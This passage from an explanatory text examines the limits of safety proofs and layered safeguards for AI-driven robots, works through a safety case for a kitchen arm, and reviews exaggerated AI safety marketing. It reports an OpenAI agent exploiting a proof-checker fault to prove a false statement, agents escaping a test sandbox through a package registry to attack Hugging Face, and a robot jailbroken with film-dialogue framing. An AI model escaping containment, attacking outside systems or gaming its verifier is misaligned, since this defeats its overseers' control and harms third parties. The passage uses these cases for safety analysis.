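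The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) sets out research priorities in AI safety, based on a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It concludes that, with current models and methods, quantitative or formal verification cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI. It still recommends further work, and notes that guarantees can apply to individual modules. This conclusion carries extra weight because three of Dalrymple's co-authors, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, served on the planning committee. In 2025, prominent supporters of verification were defending a research programme, and nobody had an established method for certifying a frontier model.

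Later work has not closed the gap. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) recommends learning world models that software can analyse formally, and cites methods for measuring the error such a model introduces when it simplifies its surroundings. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. For example, a model that is right 99.9% of the time may make most of its mistakes about children. Errors can also enter through observations, memory or planning and persist when the system updates.

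Small programs are more promising. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, describes software that extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network and rewrote it as ordinary code. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition is much easier to verify than harmless behaviour in a kitchen because it has a complete definition.

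### What a proof of safety still depends on

One example is enough to show that a program is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out a violation for every input and every number of steps. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use this difference to explain why passing a long list of tests does not prove a program safe unless somebody knows that the list is complete. A better search finds more faults, but when it finds none, the program may be safe or the search may have stopped too soon.

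A proof can cover infinitely many cases by using an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. The proof about the narrowing tube uses the margin inside the tube as its invariant.

Even then, Kang and Kim list four conditions that the proof cannot establish for itself:

- The verifier accepts only valid proofs.
- The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent, so it cannot prove both a statement and its opposite.
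- The definitions express what people mean by safety.
- The deployed system can do nothing that the mathematical model leaves out.

Verifiers sometimes have faults. A 2026 release of Lean, a widely used program for checking mathematical proofs, fixed three faults that could have let it accept invalid proofs. According to Kang and Kim, an OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of these faults to prove a false statement.

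They illustrate the fourth condition with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems. The agents escaped through a package registry, a service that supplied software and had limited access to the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testers had treated the registry as a way to download packages, but it could also send requests to other servers. Even a flawless proof would not have prevented the escape if it relied on the testers' understanding of the registry.

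A monitor such as a sandbox or an action filter therefore protects only against actions that pass through it. For the arm, the supplier has to check that a manual mode or a maintenance tool cannot send commands straight to the motors.

Kang and Kim use "assurance" in an all-or-nothing sense, in which a proof is either available or not. This suits their argument about logic, but it puts an arm with three million clean approaches in the same category as one that nobody has tested. A household choosing between the two needs to know how much confidence each arm deserves, and this definition leaves that out.

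### When the same movement can be safe or harmful

The third condition, adequate definitions, is especially hard to meet for robots that follow open-ended instructions. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that such robots need layered safeguards that take account of context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine if it goes into a mug and harmful if it goes onto someone's hand. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that the kettle's tilt, flow rate and path can be identical in both cases.

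A barrier function that depends only on the movement must give both cases the same value, so it must allow both or forbid both. To separate them, it needs other inputs, such as the position of the hand and the temperature of the water. Those inputs come from sensors and classifiers, and a mistake in any of them can make an unsafe movement look safe.

Some of the context can be written as an ordinary formula. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) describes a safety layer that works with any robot model, provided the constraints are known, explicit and smooth. "Keep the spout away from every detected hand" could meet those requirements. But it would also stop the robot from rinsing someone's hands with cool water, so the designer would need another rule to allow that. The number of such rules grows as people ask the robot to do more things.

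Other systems produce the rules while the robot is working. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a vision-language model writes safety rules for the scene in front of the robot. The researchers test it in situations where avoiding obstacles is not enough for safety, and compare it with a system whose rules were fixed in advance. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a language model to turn general safety rules into formal constraints for the current situation. A second stage produces a plan that satisfies them. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans executed under attack from 92% to below 2.5%.

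The second stage can enforce constraints exactly, but the language model writes those constraints. If they don't account for a hand beside the mug, the robot can satisfy them all and still burn someone. The measured 2.5% is therefore more informative about the whole system than the formal guarantee for its last stage, although it applies only to the attacks and scenes tested.

According to Penn Engineering, Robey and colleagues recommend that developers give the AI explicit rules, add safety checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement, and train the model on examples of safe and unsafe actions. One reason is that a user can get a model to break its rules. In an earlier experiment, researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting their instructions as film dialogue.

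The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) accepts that training a single model well can greatly reduce bad behaviour, but argues that without outside checks, nothing stops a mistaken decision from reaching the motors. It separates three questions: whether an action respects physical limits, whether it makes sense in context, and whether it fits what people intend and expect. A distance filter addresses only the first, so it would let the arm serve a cup of cleaning fluid as long as the arm kept the required distance.

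### Failures that defeat several layers at once

Layers multiply protection only when they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if each of two redundant components fails at most once in n uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses.

Suppose the arm's camera misses a person in one approach in 200, and the supplier adds a second camera that is equally good. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person in one approach in 40,000, or about 0.18 times a year. But suppose that in one approach in 1,000, a child is behind a chair that blocks both views. The remaining misses, four in 1,000 for each camera, are independent. The chance that both cameras miss is then

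0.001 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.001016

This gives 7.4 joint misses a year, about 40 times as many as the simple calculation gave. Almost all of them come from the shared blind spot, so a third camera on the same wall would hardly help. Testing each camera separately would not reveal the problem, so the supplier has to run both on the same scenes and count the cases where both fail.

Layers can share a weakness even when they don't rely on the same observations. If a language model writes the plan and a similar model checks it, the same misleading request may cause both to make a mistake. A faulty update can disable both the planner and the filter. If the planner, the filter and the final check all use the original 10 cm instead of 34.5 cm, their results will be consistent but wrong.

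Attackers make the layers even less likely to fail independently, because they look for an input that gets through all of them. Two filters might each miss 1% of ordinary attacks, but once someone finds a prompt that beats both, every copy of it may succeed. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used several previously unknown weaknesses one after another. An argument that multiplies failure rates measured on ordinary inputs does not apply to such attackers.

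According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), there is still no unifying theory of how guarantees combine across layers in systems built from several AI components. Until there is one, it helps to choose layers that work in different ways. For example, a lid on the cup prevents most burns even if no camera sees the person or a software update is faulty.

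### The argument for the arm

The supplier keeps one camera and adds a lidded cup. The claim is now that the arm will cause no more than 0.1 minor burns a year, the household's limit, while carrying hot tea in this kitchen. The test results below are invented, and the percentages are 95% upper limits.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distance rule and the lid cover the main ways the arm could burn someone | A hazard review with the household, and injury reports from similar arms | The arm carries nothing hot except tea | A cause nobody considered, such as steam |
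| Every plan keeps 34.5 cm from each detected person | An exact check of every finished plan | All commands to the motors pass through the check | A fault in the checking program, or an overlooked manual mode |
| The real gap is at least 10 cm | Measurements of tracking error and response time | People approach at 1 m/s or less | Running children and worn joints |
| The sensors miss at most 0.77% of people | 15 misses in 3,000 independent recordings | The recordings resemble this kitchen | New furniture, or too few recordings of children |
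| At most 14.2% of misses end in a knock that would spill an open cup | 20 such knocks in 200 trials with a padded dummy | The dummy moves as people do | People who step towards the arm in surprise |
| The lid leaks in at most 1% of knocks | No leaks in 300 test knocks | The lid is on and properly closed | Wear, and forgotten lids |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A calculated limit of 0.08 burns a year, against the household's 0.1 | The household can speak for its visitors | Knocks that cause no burn |
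| These conditions will persist | Logs of misses, knocks and software changes, with new tests after each change | Somebody reads the logs and can stop the arm | Changes too gradual to notice |

The figure of 0.08 comes from multiplying the yearly approaches by the three limits:

7,300 × 0.0077 × 0.142 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08

Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so tests like these have at least an 85% chance of giving three correct limits. The household might want more confidence, which the supplier could provide by running more trials.

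The constraint method by itself supplies only the second row. That row still matters, because the calculation includes no burns among the people the sensors detect. If one approach in 1,000 to a detected person ended in a hard knock, that would add about 7 knocks and 0.07 burns a year, raising the total to 0.15 burns, which is over the limit. Without the filter, the supplier would need about 11,000 approaches with no hard knock to show that such knocks were rare enough. The proof can replace many of those trials, but only if the arm's tracking and response times are as dependable as stated in the third row.

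The lid is the weakest point. At the calculated limits, there could be eight knocks a year hard enough to spill an open cup. If the household forgot the lid on 5% of trips, the expected number of burns would rise from 0.08 to 0.48. To stay within 0.1, they could forget it only about once in 400 trips, which would be hard for a busy family. A camera could check for the lid, but glare or steam could make it miss both the open cup and the person. Building the handle into the lid would be better, because the arm could not pick up a cup without a lid.

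The household also needs to decide whether the eight knocks are acceptable. It set a limit for burns but has not said how many bruises it would accept, or whether a frail visitor should be exposed to them. Until it does, the argument supports the fourth claim above, that the risk of burns is bounded, but does not show that the system is acceptably safe in use.

Published safety cases most often neglect the last row. Lee and colleagues found that no more than 10% of the studies they reviewed linked their claims to monitoring after release. The arm's supplier can name the events that reopen the case: a software update, a new person in the home, a rearranged kitchen, or more misses in a month than expected from the tests. At the tested rate of one in 200, the sensors should miss about three people a month. If the logs record ten misses, the supplier should stop the arm and find out what has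 changed, even if nobody has been hurt.

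## Wording the claim for the public

The supplier's argument for the arm fills an eight-row table, but most buyers will see only a sentence on the box. A parent may decide from that sentence whether to let the arm near a toddler. Several people usually rewrite a research claim before it reaches a box, and each has a reason to shorten it.

### How a claim grows

Suppose the arm's planner began as a university project. This invented chain follows one result from the theorem to the shop.

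| Stage | Wording | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | If the filter's condition holds at every step, every planned waypoint is at least 34.5 cm from each detected person | |
| Abstract | We prove that our planner keeps a safe distance from people, with no violations in a million simulated approaches | The condition, the distance and the word "detected" |
| Press release | New robot planner is provably safe around people, with no violations in a million tests | That the property is a distance, and that the tests were simulated |
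| News story | Scientists build a robot arm that can't hurt you | The tests and how many there were |
| Product page | Proven safe for your family | That the proof concerned a research planner, not this product |

Together, these edits give parents a promise about injuries to children, which nobody involved studied. Most of the edits look harmless on their own. "Safe distance" is easier to read than "34.5 cm", and "tests" is shorter than "simulated approaches".

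Writers who summarize a safety result for the public usually cut the assumptions first, because assumptions make sentences long. Without them, "safe" no longer refers to a formula, and readers take it to mean that nobody will get hurt. Cutting "simulated" makes a result from a physics program read as a claim about real places, such as kitchens. The number of trials matters because "no violations" reads the same after 30 trials as after a million.

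A claim can become too broad before a press officer sees the paper. Gadginmath and colleagues' title contains "provably safe", and Ji and colleagues' contains "almost surely safe", but both guarantees depend on conditions that the titles leave out. A press officer who copied either title word for word could therefore mislead readers.

### Where the exaggeration enters

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) investigates where exaggeration in science news starts. The researchers collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three things that went beyond the journal article: more direct advice to readers, stronger claims about causes, and conclusions about humans from research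 that did not involve humans.

They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. A release that changed "drinking wine is associated with cancer" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk" moved up the scale, so it counted as exaggerated.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
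| Causes inferred from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans inferred from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last row, which covers studies of animals, cells or simulations, is the closest parallel to AI safety claims. An exaggerated press release about such a study might describe "a pregnant woman's stress" when no woman took part. "The robot avoided every person" exaggerates in the same way if both the robot and the people were simulated.

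Sumner and colleagues summarise that row with an odds ratio of 56, which is easy to misreport as "56 times as common". Exaggerated stories were about nine times as common after an exaggerated release, at 86% compared with 10%. The odds ratio is larger because odds compare the stories that exaggerated with those that didn't, so 86% gives odds of about 6 to 1 and 10% gives about 1 to 9.

The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. The press officer and the journalist might each have exaggerated an exciting article independently. However, journalists rely heavily on press releases. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists, because scientists normally help draft a release and approve it before it goes out.

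Their method also misses any exaggeration in the journal article, because the article is the baseline. By this measure, a press release that repeated the words "provably safe" from a paper's title would count as accurate. A similar study of AI research would need a stricter baseline, such as the theorem or the table of results.

Exaggeration did not clearly attract more coverage. In all three categories, the share of releases that led to at least one news story was about 7 percentage points higher when the release exaggerated, but chance could explain each difference. The confidence intervals also allowed for a real advantage of more than 20 points. A follow-up, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), gave mixed results. Releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims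 got more (66% against 49%), though chance could explain the second difference.

The exaggeration rates depend on which wording changes count as exaggeration. A later replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, found similar results for causal claims but noted that readers don't consistently distinguish "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with". Ignoring changes among such phrases lowers the rates, although news claims still follow those in the press releases. For AI claims, replacing "can reduce" with "may reduce" probably matters less than deleting "in simulation".

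### A trial of more cautious press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether better press releases lead to better news. Nine British press offices sent them draft health press releases, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of these to four groups. For one group, they suggested wording for the headline and main claim that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For another, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion.

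The randomised comparison found small effects. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories where the researchers had tried to improve the claims and 52% where they had not. For the main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that chance could explain.

The comparison was weak because the press offices had already become more careful. Among releases about observational studies, 91% had a suitably cautious main claim when the researchers intervened, compared with 82% when they did not. The releases differed so little that the news could hardly differ much either.

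Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final content. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did and in 32% when it did not. This difference is much larger, but the comparison is no longer randomised, and careful press offices may also deal with careful journalists.

Neither comparison found that matching the headline and main claim to the evidence reduced coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases reached the news either way. Releases that contained an explicit caveat or statement about causes got more coverage, 66% compared with 52%, although this comparison again grouped releases by their content rather than by random assignment.

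Even when a press release included a statement of a limitation, only 20% of the news stories did. If "provably safe" appears in the headline and "in simulation" appears in the sixth paragraph, most readers will probably never learn about the simulation. The limitation is more likely to reach them if the headline or main claim would make no sense without it.

Press offices can also improve without a trial. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report that these overstatements fell after the 2014 study. They were careful to write "following" in the title rather than "because of", which would have claimed that the study caused the fall.

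All these studies concern health research. AI companies often announce products without a journal article that reporters can check, so their rates of exaggeration could be quite different.

### Legal citations "free of hallucinations"

Lawyers have submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented, a type of error known as hallucination. Legal publishers responded with retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the question. This is soft guidance, since the model can still misread or ignore the documents. But LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext claimed that its product did not make up facts.

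To test such claims, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote or collected 202 questions for *Hallucination-Free?* and registered them publicly before the evaluation, so that they could not choose questions the products got wrong. They put the questions to three products and to GPT-4, which had no legal database, then checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

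The three products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, all less than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI, the best of them, answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated in a third of its answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which is mostly less dangerous because an incomplete answer makes no false claim.

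LexisNexis's claim could still be true in a narrow sense. The peer-reviewed version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), explains that the links did lead to real legal documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by another judge. By this standard, a program that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinated citations.

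Software can ensure that every link leads to a real document almost as easily as it can enforce valid syntax. But a lawyer also needs the document to support the argument, which is much harder to check. Advertising the guarantee of real links in words that suggest the documents support the argument is the same mistake as printing "provably safe" on the arm's box.

The percentages apply to this set of questions, not to ordinary legal work. Twenty-two of the 202 questions contained a deliberate false premise, such as that a pedestrian could commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. A firm whose lawyers rarely ask questions with false premises might see fewer errors. The rates also have some sampling uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the lowest is about 12% to 23%.

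The companies disputed the findings. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its internal tests showed a lower rate. LexisNexis had released a new version by the time the results appeared, and said it promised real linked citations, not perfection. The tests ended in April 2024, so 17% and 33% are not reliable error rates for products on sale in 2026.

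A court decision from April 2026 suggests that AI legal tools can still produce citations that are real but unsound. In *U.S. v. Farris*, a lawyer filed a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel that cited real authorities but misquoted them and made misleading arguments from them. The appeals court held that citing real cases did not excuse him. It ruled on the lawyer's duty to check his work, not on the company's advertising, and one brief can't show how often the tool makes such errors.

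### Two university announcements

Stanford's announcement of the legal study, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, matches the paper well.

| Announcement | Paper |
|---|---|
| Legal models hallucinate in "1 out of 6 (or More) Benchmarking Queries" | Rates from 17% to 33% on just over 200 questions |
| The tools make fewer errors than general-purpose models such as GPT-4 | The same finding |
| The providers gave no hard evidence for their claims | The same criticism, with the providers' statements quoted |

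The headline includes the denominator, and "benchmarking" shows that the questions came from a test. "Or more" is vague, since the worst product's rate was twice as high, and "legal models" is broader than the three products tested. But a reader of the headline alone would still get roughly the right idea. The announcement also describes the improvement over GPT-4 as substantial, which a writer seeking a scandal might have left out.

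Announcements can overstate danger as well as safety. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, opens by claiming that robots powered by popular AI models are unsafe for general-purpose use in the real world. The results she describes are mostly answers from language models. Every model approved at least one command that could lead to serious harm, and several rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a knife. The title of the paper she describes, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence and Unlawful Actions*, is more precise because it describes a risk. A separate check on a robot's movements might block a command that its language model had approved.

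"At least one command" also leaves out the failure rate. A model fails this test whether it approves one harmful command in ten or one in 10,000. The result refutes any claim that these models never approve dangerous commands, and it supports the researchers' advice not to let a language model control a robot alone, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how often a particular robot would hurt someone.

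### An error rate without a unit

Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' notes, and at least four Texas hospitals used it. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the company stated on its website a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the state's attorney general called the claim "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it might have broken the Texas law against deceptive trade practices. In a settlement, Pieces agreed either to explain clearly what its advertised metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* adds that the explanation must define each metric.

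The settlement did not establish that the rate was wrong. Pieces denied breaking the law and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

The definition matters because a rate of 1 per 100,000 could be per summary or per statement. Suppose a hospital produces 500 summaries a day, each with 20 statements. It can expect one severe error every 200 days if the rate is per summary, or every ten days if it is per statement.

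Showing that the rate is this low also takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. A company that has done it has good reason to publish the details.

### Weapons scanners and cars that need a driver

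Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered scanners to schools and stadiums. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In one alleged failure, a student brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner, and the knife was used to stab another student. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

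Buyers of a weapons scanner, like buyers of a classifier for harmful text, need to know how often it makes each kind of error. Evolv could have advertised, for a given setting, the share of weapons its scanners found and the share of harmless people they stopped. The FTC's announcement does not explain what the 50% is a share of. If it means that half of all harmless pupils set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 people every morning, but if it means that half of the alarms were false, the school might search very few.

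The complaint also covered testing. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Evolv had promoted a report by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test and remove unfavourable results from the report. If so, a school that asked for independent evidence would still have been misled.

Evolv agreed to an order that forbids misleading claims about detection, false alarms and test results, and allows certain schools to cancel their contracts. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. The order settled the case without a trial, so the failures remain allegations.

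After a hearing in the case against Tesla, a judge in California's administrative court concluded that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, because the cars need an attentive driver. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted that conclusion. The department reduced the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars.

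Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But it sued to overturn the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes its argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear, repeated statements that the car was not autonomous.

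The same article, itself a report about misleading language, states that the judge found Tesla "guilty" of false advertising. That word is inaccurate because it belongs to criminal trials, and this was a decision about licences.

### What the law can reach

These cases differ in how much anyone has established.

| Case | Status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research tools | Researchers measured the errors | The vendors dispute the results, and the products have changed |
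| Pieces | Settlement with Texas | Whether the advertised rate was wrong |
| Evolv | Complaint and agreed order | Whether the alleged failures happened as described |
| Tesla and California | Finding after a hearing | Tesla has asked a court to reverse it |
| Tesla and its customers | Private lawsuit | Whether the customers' allegations are true |

American law against deceptive practices does not depend on a special definition of AI safety. The Evolv complaint covered both false and unsupported claims, so a company can face a complaint over a statement that might turn out to be true. State consumer laws, such as the one in Texas, work similarly. These laws mainly concern statements that help sell something. A product page that quotes a theorem from a journal can be an advertisement, though the theorem in the journal usually isn't.

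The federal provision the FTC used against Evolv lets courts order changes in future conduct but not refunds of past payments. Ferguson supported letting schools cancel their contracts because this only stopped future charges, but he still thought it was at the very edge of the FTC's authority.

In October 2026, a federal appeals court ended the class status of a lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that there was no proof that every customer in the group had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling did not address whether the statement was accurate.

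California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids companies that train the largest AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The law would therefore not cover a claim that a kitchen robot never burns anyone, though ordinary consumer law would.

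### A claim that outsiders cannot check

A developer can also state nothing false but omit what readers need to judge a claim. In 2026, Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised Anthropic's account of an AI system's computer security abilities in remarks published by the institute, objecting that it gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate. She said Anthropic justified withholding the system from the public on safety grounds, but that this also prevented independent experts from checking the claims and helped the company's image. Another commentator, Ajder, rejected the description "security theatre" and thought the claims appeared substantial.

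Both could be right, because a substantial claim can still lack the numbers needed to judge it. Suppose a system reports 1,000 software flaws and 900 are real. That would be impressive unless an existing tool finds 850 of the same flaws. If only 100 of the 1,000 are real, engineers will spend most of their time on false alarms.

A developer can have a good reason to restrict access to a system that helps people break into computers. This is a weaker reason for withholding error rates, because the developer can publish totals without describing any individual flaw and can let outside testers work under a confidentiality agreement.

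### Do readers need simpler claims?

There is a reasonable case for short, confident wording. Few people will read a safety case, and a warning that lists every possible problem may hide the one that matters. Too much caution can also hide progress. If a supplier's software checks every plan exactly, writing that the arm "may help to maintain distance from people" would understate what the software does.

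The evidence supports part of this argument. News stories usually drop the caveats, so a long list of limitations at the end of a release will not reach many readers. Adams and colleagues left strong wording in place when a study was an experiment that could support it, and suggested hedges for correlations. For the arm, this would mean writing "checks every plan" without a hedge for the exact check, and giving a rate with a denominator for the sensors.

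But a claim can be both short and accurate. Tesla added one word, "Supervised", to the product's name to tell buyers that the car needs a driver. It had defended the older names by pointing to warnings elsewhere, but the administrative judge still found the names misleading. Adams and colleagues also cite research in which caveats made scientists seem less certain to readers without making the story less interesting.

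Choosing which limitation to keep is difficult. One test is which missing fact would most change what the reader does. Knowing that the arm's sensors sometimes miss people might change where a parent puts the high chair, while knowing the internal details of the filter would change very little.

### Writing the claim for the arm

An accurate claim about a constrained system can follow this form:

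1. [Named version] checks [which output] for [which property], whenever [main assumption] holds.
2. In [number] [real or simulated] trials, [number] failed, as judged by [whom].
3. In [setting], people can expect up to [amount of harm] per [period of use], compared with [accepted limit or alternative].
4. These figures do not cover [most important exclusion]. To stay within them, [what the user must do].

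The first line is for what the supplier has proved or checked exactly, and the second is for what somebody measured. Separating them keeps readers from thinking that the proof's certainty extends to the sensors. If the supplier can't fill in the third line, its claim is about outputs or test results and should leave out the word "safe".

The supplier's first draft for the arm reads:

> Our AI arm is provably safe around your family. In a million tests, it never touched anyone.

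Each part of it needs a different repair.

| First draft | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Provably safe" | The proof covers distances in a plan | Describe the distance check |
| "Around your family" | The supplier has tested too little with running children | State the exclusion |
| "In a million tests" | They were simulated, with a detector that never missed | Use the 3,000 real recordings |
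| "It never touched anyone" | Real people can expect some knocks | Give the expected number |

Using the results from the arm's safety case, the supplier could write:

> Version 2 of the arm's software rejects any planned movement with a point closer than 34.5 cm to a person its sensors detect. In our own tests, the sensors missed someone in 15 of 3,000 recorded approaches. In a kitchen like those we tested, with 20 approaches a day, we expect up to eight knocks a year hard enough to spill an open cup. With the lid always closed, we estimate no more than one minor burn in 12 years. These figures do not cover running children or hot liquids other than tea.

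This is longer than the first draft, but it gives a household figures to compare with its own limits. The box has less room, so it should carry the fact that matters most and the precaution that follows from it:

> This arm can fail to see people. Always close the lid on hot drinks.
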